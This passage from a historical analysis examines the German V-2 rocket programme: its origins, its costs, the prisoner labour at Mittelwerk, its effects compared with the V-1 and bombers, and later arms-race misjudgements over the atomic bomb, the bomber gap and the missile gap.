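Much of the quarrel was about the production plant at Peenemünde. Walther von Brauchitsch, Fritsch's successor, had ordered it in November 1938 without consulting Hitler, nearly four years before a V-2 flew successfully. Germany was short of ammunition after the Polish campaign, and in November 1939 Hitler cut the rocket program's steel quota. The cut hit the plant hardest, but Hitler let development continue within the smaller quota. Neufeld calls the decision perfectly valid. In 1941 Hitler again wanted no more than a test series until the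 rocket was proven. The army objected to this approach, which was close to buying in stages.

The cut reduced the plant's planned output to 500 rockets a year. Their warheads would have weighed less than 500 tonnes in total, which is less than the roughly 600 tons that British planners in 1937 had expected German bombers to drop on Britain every day. Yet in December 1939 Dornberger defended the plant by calling the rocket a "perhaps decisive weapon". He expected it to land within a kilometre of its target and planned to use it against warehouses, airfields and railway yards. Even with that accuracy, 500 warheads a year could not have decided a war between great powers, and Dornberger could have calculated this at the time.

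Dornberger also wrote that France, England, the United States and Russia were all working intensively on long-range rockets. When his rating was in danger again in August 1940, he cited a French rocket pioneer's secret experiments, which occupation officials had found, and the absence of any news of Goddard since 1938. He estimated that Goddard had been about two years behind Germany in 1938, which Neufeld judges was not far off, but he had no intelligence that the American government was paying for a missile. The German army had closed down the country's amateur rocket groups by 1934 to keep the subject secret, so its officers may have readily taken silence as a sign of a hidden programme.

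No rival was at work, so r in the rule for funding is zero, and Dornberger's evidence gave little reason to set it higher. Yet Neufeld found that almost everyone involved, including Hitler, seems to have believed they were in a missile race with the United States.

In June 1941 Fritz Todt, the armaments minister, wanted to move building resources from the army to the Luftwaffe, and complained, "In Peenemünde they are building a paradise." Dornberger now made a new case for the rocket, offering it as a relief for the bombers attacking England, especially London and the ports. It could be fired by day or night in any weather, and there was no defence against it. In a paper for Hitler the next month, he stressed the damage it would do to British morale. The timing was poor, because the Luftwaffe had just bombed British cities for most of a year without breaking civilian morale.

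On 20 August 1941 Dornberger and von Braun met Hitler and showed him a film that ended with a warning about foreign competition. In a note written the next day, Dornberger reported that Hitler had called the rocket "of revolutionary importance for the conduct of warfare in the whole world". Dornberger had an interest in recording a success, but the rocket program received a higher rating in September, which supports his account. He later left the meeting out of his memoirs, and in 1962 he said that Hitler had had "absolutely nothing to do with the rocket program" before 1943.

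Hitler also said that a few thousand rockets a year would be unwise and that Germany should make hundreds of thousands. He was right that small numbers would achieve little, but German planners soon found that making as many as he wanted would take up the country's entire aircraft industry. They eventually settled on 5,000 a year without telling him. A year's warheads would have matched about eight days of the bombing that British planners had forecast in 1937.

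### From one good flight to mass production

Dornberger had gambled on a first launch by the end of 1941. The first attempt came in June 1942 and failed, as did the second in August. In late September he warned the staff at Peenemünde that Hitler did not believe in the guidance system, that the new armaments minister, Albert Speer, doubted the project would succeed, and that even the head of Army Ordnance was beginning to doubt their word. On 3 October the third rocket flew 190 km along its intended course.

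That flight showed that such a rocket could fly, and it came when Hitler badly wanted a way to hit back at Britain. The RAF had been burning German cities since March, and the war was turning against him. Hitler approved planning for mass production on 22 November, and a month later Speer told Dornberger that production itself could go ahead. Many of the winter's test rockets failed, but this had little effect on the decision.

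The rocket was far from finished. By Dornberger's figures, 70 per cent of the production models failed when crews began training with them in Poland a year later: 10 per cent lost thrust and fell back on the launch site, 20 per cent exploded on the way up and 40 per cent blew apart a few miles above the ground. He counted some 60,000 design changes between the supposed design freeze and the end of the war. An earlier factory would therefore have produced defective rockets sooner. Neufeld concludes that the disputes over priority delayed development by a few months, perhaps a few more if one includes the effect of too many projects sharing the top priority rating, and that technical difficulty caused the rest of the delay.

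In Dornberger's best-known story, Hitler watched a film of the October flight on 7 July 1943, declared that the rocket could decide the war and apologised for having doubted it. Hitler was enthusiastic, but Speer had already given the programme its top rating on 2 June. Dornberger attributed Hitler's earlier doubts to a dream Hitler had had that no rocket would ever reach England. The British official history repeats this, though Neufeld found no evidence for the dream except Dornberger's word. The story suited Dornberger because it let him blame the delay on Hitler and draw attention away from the unrealistic deadlines he himself had accepted to keep the programme going.

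Speer's recollections were also self-serving. Neufeld does not believe his claim that he helped Peenemünde without Hitler's permission. But Speer later admitted that he had been infatuated with the technology, which fits his record of supervising construction at Peenemünde from 1939 and helping to protect the project from cuts.

Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, made the rocket harder to abandon, though he had no part in choosing it. From 1943 he promised Germans "wonder weapons" that would reverse the course of the war and avenge the bombing of Germany. Neufeld's *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”* describes the disillusionment that followed when the V-1 flying bomb, launched against London in June 1944, fell short of these promises. V-2 attacks began that September, but Goebbels waited two months to announce them.

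### Whether anyone compared it with other weapons

In March 1942 the Luftwaffe asked for a "theoretical investigation" of the rocket's worth, and Hitler refused. The Luftwaffe had its own interests in the matter. It resented the army's claim that its rocket could do the bombers' work, and that spring it began developing the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft with a simple jet engine. The V-1 carried about the same warhead as the V-2 and was much cheaper and quicker to build, though fighters and guns could shoot it down.

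Speer later set up a commission to compare the V-1 and V-2. It visited Peenemünde on 26 May 1943 and recommended both. Neufeld suspects that its main purpose was to protect Speer from criticism, because Speer had already dismissed the V-1 as no threat to the rocket. Comparing the two missiles also left out the fighters, guns and radar that Germany could have had instead. Dornberger knew that the rocket competed with these. When he wanted more factory capacity for its electronics early in 1943, he said openly that the radar programme would suffer.

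He did compare the rocket with bombers, and in 1962 he gave figures. A rocket cost about $38,000 and a bomber $1,250,000, and in 1940 and 1941 a German bomber could fly over England no more than three times before the British shot it down. On these figures, each bomber flight cost about $417,000, the price of eleven rockets, not counting the loss of the crew.

The result depends heavily on the figure of three flights per bomber. It implies that the British shot down a third of the bombers each time, a higher rate than the Americans suffered in either of their 1943 raids on Schweinfurt. If the defenders shot down one in twenty, a bomber would last twenty flights on average, at $62,500 each. A bomber carrying two tonnes would then deliver explosives more cheaply than the rocket. Dornberger also took his prices from publications of 1957 and 1962, and his price for a single rocket appears to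 leave out Germany's development costs. The losses of 1940 and 1941 were a good reason to look for an alternative to the bomber, but a serious comparison would have used wartime costs, tested a range of loss rates and included the V-1.

### Prisoners in the tunnels

By 1943 Germany was so short of labour that the programme turned to concentration camps for workers. In April Arthur Rudolph, its chief production engineer, saw prisoners at work in an aircraft factory and recommended using prisoners to build the rocket, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Engineers*. Dornberger and the plant's managers agreed, and the first prisoners arrived at Peenemünde on 17 June. The documents recording these decisions contradict the engineers' later claim that the SS had forced slave labour on them.

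The RAF bombed Peenemünde on the night of 17 August. Eight days later, von Braun chaired a meeting that recommended moving production underground and using camp labour. On 28 August the SS brought 107 prisoners from Buchenwald to tunnels near Nordhausen, in central Germany, that became the Mittelwerk factory. The camp there was called Dora, later Mittelbau.

The prisoners had to turn a fuel store into a factory, and for months most of them also lived in it. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* describes bunks four levels high beside tunnels where blasting continued, twelve-hour shifts, little water, and oil drums cut in half for toilets. Registered deaths rose from 5 in September 1943 to 669 in January 1944. Counting the 3,000 dying or extremely ill prisoners whom the SS sent away, the real toll was nearly 6,000 by the beginning of April. V-2 assembly had begun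 around the turn of the year.

Conditions improved in the spring, when the SS moved the prisoners to barracks above ground. Between 5,000 and 6,000 of them worked for the factory alongside 2,000 to 3,000 German civilians. In June the company had to order the Germans to stop beating and stabbing prisoners. It also required staff to report suspected saboteurs to the SS, which hanged prisoners for sabotage, often with little proof. From September 1944 the factory produced 600 to 700 rockets a month. The rocket had so many technical faults that sabotage does not explain its frequent failures.

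The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *History of the concentration camp* estimates that about 60,000 people passed through the Mittelbau camps and at least 20,000 of them died. Not all of these deaths were due to the rocket. The camp historian Jens-Christian Wagner has shown that most prisoners never made weapons but worked in digging and construction, often for other underground projects. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 deaths to the V-2 programme, about twice as many as V-2 attacks caused.

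In his 1962 lecture, Dornberger mentioned the underground factory but not the prisoners. He also described the site as almost ready when the RAF attacked Peenemünde, though the first prisoners did not arrive to convert it until ten days after the raid. In 1969 von Braun gave evidence for the trial of three former SS men from the Dora camp, and told the press afterwards that he bore no personal responsibility. In a memo of 15 August 1944, he had described going to Buchenwald to select prisoners for the factory and arranging their transfer to Dora.

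## What the V-2 cost and achieved, as recounted since 1945

Writers since 1945 have given very different estimates of what the V-2 cost. The best-known estimate, which also covers the V-1, is that Germany could have built about 24,000 fighters with the resources it put into V-weapons in 1944 and 1945. Neufeld estimates that the army's rocket programme cost roughly half a billion wartime dollars. Popular accounts give a figure of two or three billion, at least as much as the United States spent on the atomic bomb. All of these estimates can be checked against the number of missiles Germany built and the price of each.

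### Rockets built and the price of each

Georg Rickhey, who became general director of the Mittelwerk factory in April 1944, told American investigators that Germany had built 6,915 V-2s by the end of March 1945. The armaments ministry's records show 5,951. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) prints both sets of figures and notes that Rickhey's for the last three months probably show planned rather than actual output. German crews fired about 3,200 rockets at enemy targets, and Rickhey thought engineers had used up about 3,000 more in trying to make the rocket work. So many rockets were still bursting in the air in June 1944 that Hitler cut production to 156 a month until engineers had fixed the fault.

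A V-2 is usually priced at 100,000 marks in January 1944 and 50,000 in March 1945. The price fell because later rockets took less labour. Rickhey estimated that the hundredth rocket from the factory took 17,000 hours of work, the thousandth took 7,500, and the ten-thousandth would have taken 3,500. The hours fell by about a fifth each time total output doubled, and at that rate the first 6,000 rockets took an average of about 6,300 hours each. Rickhey also gave a price of 56,000 marks, but for the ten-thousandth rocket, which Germany never built. Other prices leave out parts of the weapon. For example, the blogger ckalitin cites a museum figure of 100,000 marks, later 75,000, that excludes the warhead and the guidance system.

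Each V-2 cost 50,000 to 100,000 marks to manufacture, so 6,000 of them cost 300 to 600 million marks. Germany also paid for research, test stands, factories and the many rockets that failed in trials. When ckalitin spreads research over the rockets launched, the cost comes to about 500,000 marks a launch, or 1.6 billion marks for 3,200 launches. Multiplying the factory price by the number of rockets fired leaves out at least four-fifths of that total.

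### Where 24,000 fighters might come from

Later writers credit the figure of 24,000 fighters to the US Strategic Bombing Survey. The survey's aircraft division wrote a chapter on V-weapons that gives their output, production hours and price, but neither that chapter nor the division's summary contains the figure or a method for reaching it. The summary gives some reason to doubt the figure, because the division reported there that no large share of V-weapon production came directly out of the aircraft industry, although Hitler's insistence on missiles at times seriously disrupted the industry's supply of labour and materials.

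The figure is also very large. An account of the rocket programme on the website Weapons and Warfare compares it with German output of 36,000 aircraft a year. At that rate, V-weapons would have taken as much effort as half of all the aircraft Germany built between January 1944 and March 1945.

We can test the estimate by dividing what Germany spent on missiles by 24,000, which gives what each fighter would have had to cost. This first requires an estimate of the V-1's price. The ministry recorded 30,257 V-1s, and each took about 800 hours to build without its warhead. Rickhey's price for the V-2 works out at 16 marks per hour of labour, including materials. At that rate, a V-1 would have cost 12,800 marks, which is probably too high because it needed little precision work and few scarce materials.

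| What the total covers | Marks | Price of each of 24,000 fighters |
|---|---|---|
| 5,951 V-2s at 56,000 marks | 333 million | 14,000 |
| The same V-2s, and 30,257 V-1s at 12,800 marks | 721 million | 30,000 |
| V-2s at 100,000 marks, and the V-1s | 982 million | 41,000 |
| V-2s at 500,000 marks a launch, and the V-1s | 2.0 billion | 83,000 |

A twin-engine Ju 88 bomber cost about 350,000 marks, so a single-engine fighter would have cost 87,500 marks if its price was a quarter of that. Only the last row comes near the famous estimate, but that row includes research Germany had paid for since the 1930s, while the estimate is supposed to cover only 1944 and 1945. The money spent on the missiles built in those two years would have bought roughly 8,000 to 11,000 fighters.

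Comparing labour hours produces an even lower number. The two missiles together took about 62 million hours. In October 1944 the German airframe industry employed some 425,000 people, and Germany was completing 3,000 to 4,000 aircraft a month. Even at 4,000, more than a hundred people worked for a month on each airframe. Just under half of them worked directly on production, so if they worked 250 hours a month, an average airframe took about 12,000 hours. The hours spent on missiles would then have built about 5,000 airframes, without engines. This estimate is on the low side, because a small fighter needed less work than an average aircraft, and the missile hours may leave out much of the suppliers' work. But neither the published hours nor the published prices support 24,000. A total that also counted the tunnels, the concrete launching sites and the troops might come closer, but it would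 measure the cost of the whole V-weapon effort, not of the missiles.

### Half a billion dollars or three billion

Neufeld's figure of half a billion dollars covers the army's V-2 but not the Luftwaffe's V-1. It is fairly close to the 1.6 billion marks above, though how close depends on the exchange rate. At the official pre-war rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, 1.6 billion marks is $640 million. At four marks to the dollar it is $400 million, and at the ten marks that the American occupation forces used in 1945 it is $160 million.

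No exchange rate between wartime marks and dollars is right, because nobody could freely exchange the two currencies. The dollar total is therefore uncertain, but each country's spending can still be compared as a share of its economy. A reader quoted by coolbert (2013), in *Vee IV*, goes too far in concluding from the lack of free exchange that comparisons of spending in the two currencies are meaningless.

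The blog post *Nazi Germany's V1 and V2 programs cost 50% more than the Manhattan* (2019) makes a popular claim in its title. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion, so the V-weapons would have cost $3 billion, or 7.5 billion marks at the official rate. Subtracting a generous 400 million for the V-1s leaves 7.1 billion, or nearly 1.2 million marks for each V-2 built, about twelve times the highest usual factory price. Research and plant would have to account for more than 6 billion marks, about twenty times what Dornberger said the army spent on building and running its part of Peenemünde.

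The V-weapons were arguably about as heavy a burden for Germany as the Manhattan Project was for the United States, though they did not cost more dollars. The American economy in 1944 was a little more than three times the size of Germany's, so the half a billion dollars spent on the V-2 was equivalent to about $1.7 billion for the United States. With the V-1 included, the burden was close to that of the Manhattan Project. However, Germany also took labour and goods from the countries it occupied, so the burden was lighter than a comparison with the German economy alone suggests.

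Unpaid labour explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. The Mittelwerk's 6,000 or so prisoners worked an average of 70 hours a week. Had the company paid them one mark an hour, roughly the German industrial wage, it would have spent another 1.8 million marks a month. Even assigning all of this to the V-2 would have added less than 3,000 marks to the cost of each rocket. Wages for the prisoners who dug the tunnels would add to that. Calculations in marks or dollars also leave out the lives of the prisoners who died.

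### Explosive delivered and people killed

Germany fired 3,200 V-2s carrying about 2,400 tonnes of explosive, some of which never reached a target. The Allies dropped 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war, 1.36 million of them inside Germany, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1946). Those tonnages include bomb casings, so they should be compared with the V-2's whole warhead, which weighed just under a tonne. By that measure, all the V-2s together carried about a quarter of 1 per cent of the weight dropped on Germany. In the last ten months of the war, the Allies dropped more than 3,000 tons on Germany on an average day, about as much as the V-2s delivered in their entire campaign of nearly seven months.

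About a thousand V-2s landed in the London area. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimates that they killed 2,700 people, seriously injured 6,500 and slightly injured another 15,000. The Germans fired about 1,600 at Antwerp, more than at London, because the Allied armies were using its port. These killed some 1,700 people, more than 500 of them when one rocket hit a crowded cinema on 16 December 1944. Including deaths in Liège and elsewhere, V-2s killed around 5,000 people, although some accounts put the total at 9,000. Even by the higher count, that is an average of fewer than three deaths for each rocket fired.

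The V-1, with its similar warhead, is the obvious comparison, because Germany aimed it at the same cities.

| | V-1 | V-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Built | about 30,000 | about 6,000 |
| Fired at Britain and the Continent | about 14,000 | about 3,200 |
| Average hours to build one | 800 | 6,300 |
| Killed and injured in Britain | about 60,000 | about 25,000 |
| Share of those nearing England that defenders destroyed | about 55 per cent | none |

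Germany launched 7,500 V-1s against Britain. They had taken 6 million hours of work to build, and they killed or injured 10 people for every thousand hours. The roughly 1,400 V-2s it fired at England had taken nearly 9 million hours and killed or injured just under 3 people per thousand hours. Wastage does not explain the difference, because Germany lost about half of its output of each missile before firing, in trials, accidents and damage on the way to the launching sites.

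The V-2's great advantage was that nobody could shoot it down. The defenders destroyed 55 per cent of the V-1s on the way, so Germany had to launch 2.2 for each one that got through. But a V-2 took almost eight times as long to build. It would have required less production time per tonne delivered to London only if the defenders had stopped more than 87 per cent of the V-1s. By the end of August 1944 they were doing so on their best days, destroying 90 of 97 on the 28th. The case for the V-2 was therefore stronger than the average interception rate suggests, though by then the Allies were overrunning the V-1 launching sites in France and the V-1's main campaign was ending anyway.

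An earlier and larger V-2 campaign would probably not have defeated Britain, though many people still think the rocket just came too late. Smithsonian Magazine (2020) describes a museum visitor who looked at a V-2 and said it was lucky the Nazis had not had it sooner, or they might have won. The US Strategic Bombing Survey gave this idea some support, suggesting that events in London might have gone considerably differently if the campaign had begun a year earlier with ten times as many rockets. A campaign that size would have hit the London area with 10,000 rockets and killed about 27,000 people. German bombers had killed more than that in the year to July 1941, and Britain fought on. By the Survey's estimates, Allied bombing killed over ten times those 27,000 people in Germany, destroyed or badly damaged 3.6 million homes and left 7.5 million people homeless, yet Germany kept fighting until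 the Allied armies arrived.

Ten times as many rockets would also have needed ten times the fuel. Hitler wanted to open the campaign with 5,000 missiles, and Rickhey thought the fuel shortage alone made even that impractical. Rickhey also told the investigators that he had considered the weapon unready when Hitler ordered mass production in July 1943, because random hits would not justify its cost. He may have been trying to make himself look better, since the investigators complained that every senior German they questioned tried to shift the blame. But the results support his judgment, as Hunt, an RAF officer writing in his service's journal, concludes that the V-2 had no appreciable effect on the outcome of the war.

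### The rocket against a bomber

Dornberger's comparison of the rocket with a bomber was less extreme in his memoirs than in 1962. In the memoirs, he assumed that a bomber would make five or six flights over England, instead of three, and drop six to eight tons of bombs in its life. He put the cost of a rocket at 38,000 marks, the same number he later gave in dollars, and the cost of losing a bomber and its crew at thirty times as much, or 1.14 million marks.

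The German loss rate ckalitin cites for the western front after the Battle of Britain is 5.4 per cent of flights. At that rate a bomber lasted about 19 flights, so a Ju 88 carrying two tonnes each time would have delivered 37 tonnes. At 350,000 marks for the aircraft, that is about 9,500 marks a tonne. This leaves out the crew, a serious omission, but even Dornberger's figure of 1.14 million marks gives about 31,000 marks a tonne. A V-2 delivered its tonne for 50,000 to 100,000 marks at the factory price, or 500,000 with research included.

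If Dornberger was right about losses, the rocket comes out cheaper. A bomber that cost 1.14 million marks and delivered seven tonnes before the British shot it down cost 163,000 marks a tonne, more than the rocket's factory price. At 75,000 marks a rocket, the two weapons cost the same per tonne when the defenders shoot down about one bomber in eight on each flight. Germany had lost bombers at dreadful rates on particular days in 1940, but no air force could keep flying with such losses. An average over a few bad weeks was therefore a poor basis for a programme that would take years. Both sums leave out running costs, such as petrol and airfields for the bomber and launching troops for the rocket.

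### Whether more fighters would have helped

German aircraft factories delivered more fighters in 1944 than the Luftwaffe could use. Germany produced 175,000 tons of aviation fuel a month before the Allies began attacking its oil plants, but only about 5,000 tons a month by September. New pilots went into combat with less and less training. After the war, German air commanders could not explain where the new aircraft had gone. Investigators supposed that the Allies had destroyed some on the ground or in transit and that others had no fuel to fly, according to the encyclopedia article *Strategic Bombing Survey (Europe)*. By the start of 1945, the fuel shortage was forcing Germany to cut production of all fighters except the new jets.

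By the ministry's count, Germany built 1,626 V-2s before September 1944 and 4,325 afterwards. If the same labour and metal had gone into fighters, most of the fighters would have been finished when there was almost no petrol to fly them. The V-2 needed no pilot, and its alcohol fuel came largely from potatoes. So for the last eight months of the war, counting the fighters Germany could have built instead exaggerates the military loss from the rocket.

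Extra fighters would have been much more useful earlier in the war. In 1943, American bombers still had no long-range escorts, so another thousand fighters with trained pilots might have considerably increased Allied losses.

But fighter production had been low because the air force asked for so few aircraft, not because rockets took the money. The aircraft factories worked a single shift until 1943, at less than half their capacity. In 1942 Erhard Milch, who was responsible for aircraft procurement, told the air force's chief of staff, Hans Jeschonnek, that 3,600 fighters a month would be too few. Jeschonnek replied that he would not know what to do with more than 360. Hitler disliked fighters because they were defensive. In December 1943, with Allied bombs falling on German cities, he had planners cut the intended peak from 4,150 single-engined fighters a month to 2,933 so that Germany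 could build heavy bombers. Without the rockets, this government might well have spent the money on something equally unhelpful.

The rocket's opportunity cost depends on the best alternative, not the likeliest, so Hitler's poor judgement about fighters does not lower it. But that judgement does mean that one cannot simply add 24,000 fighters, or even 8,000, to the German side and ask how the war would have gone. Some of the money would have been better spent on radar electronics, and the V-1 was a better use even for someone set on bombarding London. Shortages of sheet steel, which the V-2 also needed, held V-1 production to about 3,000 a month, against plans for 6,000 and later 9,000. The labour in 6,000 V-2s would have built about 47,000 V-1s, if Germany could have found the steel and the launching ramps. The New York Review of Books describes the V-2 as perhaps "a toy that the Reich could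 not afford", and notes that Hitler did not ask whether it was in August 1941, when he expected to win the war without it.

### What the Allies spent on stopping the missiles

Defenders of the V-weapons can reply that damage to London is the wrong measure, because the weapons forced the Allies to spend far more on stopping them. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, traces this effort, code-named Crossbow, to intelligence reports of late 1942, well before either missile was ready. Aerial photographs revealed launching ramps along the French coast in the summer of 1943, and bombers began attacking them in strength that December. The American Eighth Air Force alone carried out more than 200 attacks before 10 June 1944. The usual count for the year to August 1944 is about 69,000 sorties and 122,000 tons of bombs. Crews died on these raids, and the Allies could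 have dropped the bombs on railways or oil plants instead.

That is roughly 5 per cent of the 1.44 million bomber sorties that Air & Space Forces Magazine gives for the whole European campaign, and a similar share of the tonnage. The share was much higher in the summer of 1944, when the Allies also urgently needed bombers in Normandy and over Germany. Some of the effort went into countering a threat that Germany could not have carried out. Allied planners estimated that the ski sites could launch more than 1,000 V-1s a day, or 30,000 a month, but German factories never made more than about 3,000 a month. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that the raids on production had almost no direct effect, though shortages and transport problems caused by bombing elsewhere reduced V-weapon output by about 20 per cent.

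The V-1 caused nearly all of this diversion. The ski sites were for the V-1, and the guns, fighters and barrage balloons that Britain moved to meet the missiles could not stop a V-2. The year covered by those 69,000 sorties ended before Germany fired the first V-2 at an enemy city, on 8 September 1944. The Allies did attack some V-2 targets during that year. The RAF sent 596 bombers to Peenemünde in August 1943 and lost 40, and the Americans bombed it three times the next summer. Other raids hit the concrete bunkers in northern France from which the German army had first planned to fire the rocket. The August 1943 raid delayed the V-2 by two months at most, and the army switched to mobile launchers, which were small and easy to hide.

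The Allies could do little about the V-2 once it was in use, so they spent little on countering it. Fighters searched the Dutch coast for launchers, and in March 1945 bombers aiming for a wood in The Hague missed it and killed some 500 Dutch civilians. Guns on the coast would have been useless against the rocket, so it tied down few defenders, far fewer than the V-1, which was easier to stop. Intelligence was one large exception. By Hunt's account, countering the rocket was a British priority for two to three years, but this took specialists rather than armies.

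The V-1 may have been a sensible weapon for a country that was losing. It cost perhaps 400 million marks, did more damage than the V-2, and diverted thousands of bomber sorties and a large part of Britain's air defences, which Germany could not have done any other way at the time. But the diversion did not save Germany's synthetic oil plants, which the Allies crippled in the summer of 1944, when their bombing of V-1 sites was at its heaviest.

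The argument that the V-weapons diverted Allied effort is much weaker for the V-2. Its programme cost about four times as much as all the V-1s, and most of Crossbow, the Allied campaign against the V-weapons, would have gone ahead without it. Even if a fifth of the Crossbow bombing is attributed to the V-2, it diverted 24,000 tons of bombs, about as much as the Allies dropped on Germany in eight average days in the last months of the war.

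### What the rocket was worth to other states

The victors were eager to acquire the V-2's technology. According to a history on Weapons and Warfare, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff created Project Overcast in July 1945 to bring 350 German specialists to the United States, officially for a limited time. Von Braun's group stayed, and by 1958 the US Army had deployed its Redstone missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead. The Soviet Union copied the V-2 with the help of other German engineers and fielded a nuclear missile in 1956. Britain, which along with Belgium had been the rocket's main victim, was cautious about exploiting the technology. Hunt suggests that this caution limited Britain's later ambitions in space and its strategic forces.

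A nuclear warhead removed the V-2's worst faults, its inaccuracy and its price. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, six times the explosive in all the V-2s that Germany fired. A missile with such a warhead could miss by a mile or two and still destroy much of a city, and one missile that got through justified a price that was absurd for a tonne of ordinary explosive. The lack of any defence against the missile also mattered far more. The V-2 itself could not carry the Hiroshima bomb, which weighed more than four tonnes, because the rocket could lift only about one. It took a decade of work on larger rockets and lighter bombs to produce a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead.

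Germany got nothing from that decade. It had no nuclear weapon and no prospect of one before its defeat, and Becker and Dornberger had not asked for the rocket to carry one. Most of the later value also depended on the American and Soviet governments' own spending. What they took from Peenemünde saved them some years of research, and to produce it Germany had used resources it needed in a war that it lost.

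## The atomic bomb, the bomber gap and the missile gap, 1939 to 1962

The atomic bomb is the hardest case for anyone who doubts promises of decisive weapons, because it worked as its advocates had said it would. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to build a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb, and that Germany might be working on one. Six years later a single bomb destroyed Hiroshima. But the scientists who pressed for the bomb believed they were racing Germany, which had decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt to build one. In the 1950s American officials also overestimated a rival's progress, this time in Soviet bombers and missiles.

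### What the bomb cost and what it did to Japan

The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 prices over five fiscal years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). In its peak year it took 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that 0.4 per cent of American GDP today would be about $122 billion. For a single weapon, this was a heavy burden on the United States, roughly equal to that of the V-weapons on Germany, but the B-29 bomber, which carried the bombs to Japan, cost about 50 per cent more than the project.

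The Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender by radio on 15 August, citing the enemy's "new and most cruel bomb". Historians still disagree about how far the bombs caused the surrender, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Manchuria within hours. Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow would broker a peace, so the invasion ended their last diplomatic plan. Hirohito mentioned the Soviet attack but not the bomb when he explained the surrender to his soldiers and sailors on 17 August. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack, and Richard Frank gives more to the bomb.

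The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. Critics reply that the survey's interviews with Japanese leaders support those dates less than its report suggests. Conventional bombing had already done enormous damage, and one raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed roughly 100,000 people. Even if the survey was right and the atomic bomb shortened the war by little or nothing, the bomb worked, and any state without one would be in grave danger from an enemy that had it.

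### The race with Germany

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, Germany had excellent physicists, and in 1940 it captured the Norwegian plant that was the main source of heavy water, a material useful in reactors. Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941, after British scientists concluded that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war.

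German officials came to the opposite conclusion. Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, summarises their reasons in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. In June 1942 Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years and so come too late, and Germany needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons. Their estimate was fairly good, since even the United States did not test a bomb until July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Speer recalled that the physicists asked for so little money that he offered them more. They kept working on a small reactor, which never achieved a chain reaction. Before the end of 1942, the same government approved mass production of the V-2.

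The Allies were slow to find this out. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof. He got it in November 1944, when the American Alsos mission captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, heard much the same from a British colleague that autumn and became the only scientist to resign for that reason.

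Rotblat later described why his colleagues stayed. Many wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Officials had been discussing Japanese targets since 1943. They also had to account for a great deal of money, and in March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that the project would face a relentless investigation if it failed.

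Once the Allies knew that Germany had no serious programme, r in the funding rule (the effect on the rival's chances) was zero. But the government had already built the factories, so C, which counts only resources not yet spent, was also much smaller. The bomb could now pass the rule on its own merits, as a weapon against Japan, even if it would not have passed in 1941 without the German threat. A mistaken race is hard to stop because a government commits most of the money before it learns of the mistake, and finishing then looks cheap.

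### The bomber gap

In July 1955 American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, a new four-engined jet bomber, flying past in three groups. Air force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many as it displayed. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of the early estimates, the same ten aircraft had apparently flown past more than once. The journalist Fred Kaplan says nobody has confirmed this, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap.

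The air show mattered because it fitted a calculation analysts were already making. They knew the size of the Bison factory from German wartime photographs. They assumed the factory worked two shifts, that it would become more efficient with practice, and that a second factory would follow. They also assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to attack a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers, and they interpreted the production evidence in light of that number.

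In March 1956, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, a slower propeller-driven bomber, in service by mid-1959. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears. In October 1963, American analysts counted only 180 to 205 Soviet heavy bombers, including tankers, which was less than a third of the 700 forecast for mid-1959.

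CIA economists found the mistake partly by reading the tail numbers in photographs of Bisons. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making bombers in batches of five, not ten as the air force had assumed. In July 1956 the U-2, a new high-altitude spy plane, photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them.

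In 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, and in these years the American force grew to over 2,500 bombers. The air force had planned many of these before the Moscow air show, so fear of the Soviet Bison bomber explains only part of the expansion.

### The missile gap

As forecasts of Soviet bombers fell, a similar forecast for missiles replaced them. The president's son, who worked at the White House, compared two successive estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. Between 1957 and 1958, the forecast of Soviet heavy bombers for 1960 fell from 400–600 to 100–200. The 1958 estimate also said that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1962. Kaplan thinks the air force had kept the number 500 and applied it to missiles instead of bombers.

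The United States had real reasons for alarm. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM before the United States had successfully flown one over its full range, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he was mass-producing ICBMs. A few hundred could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States without a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack.

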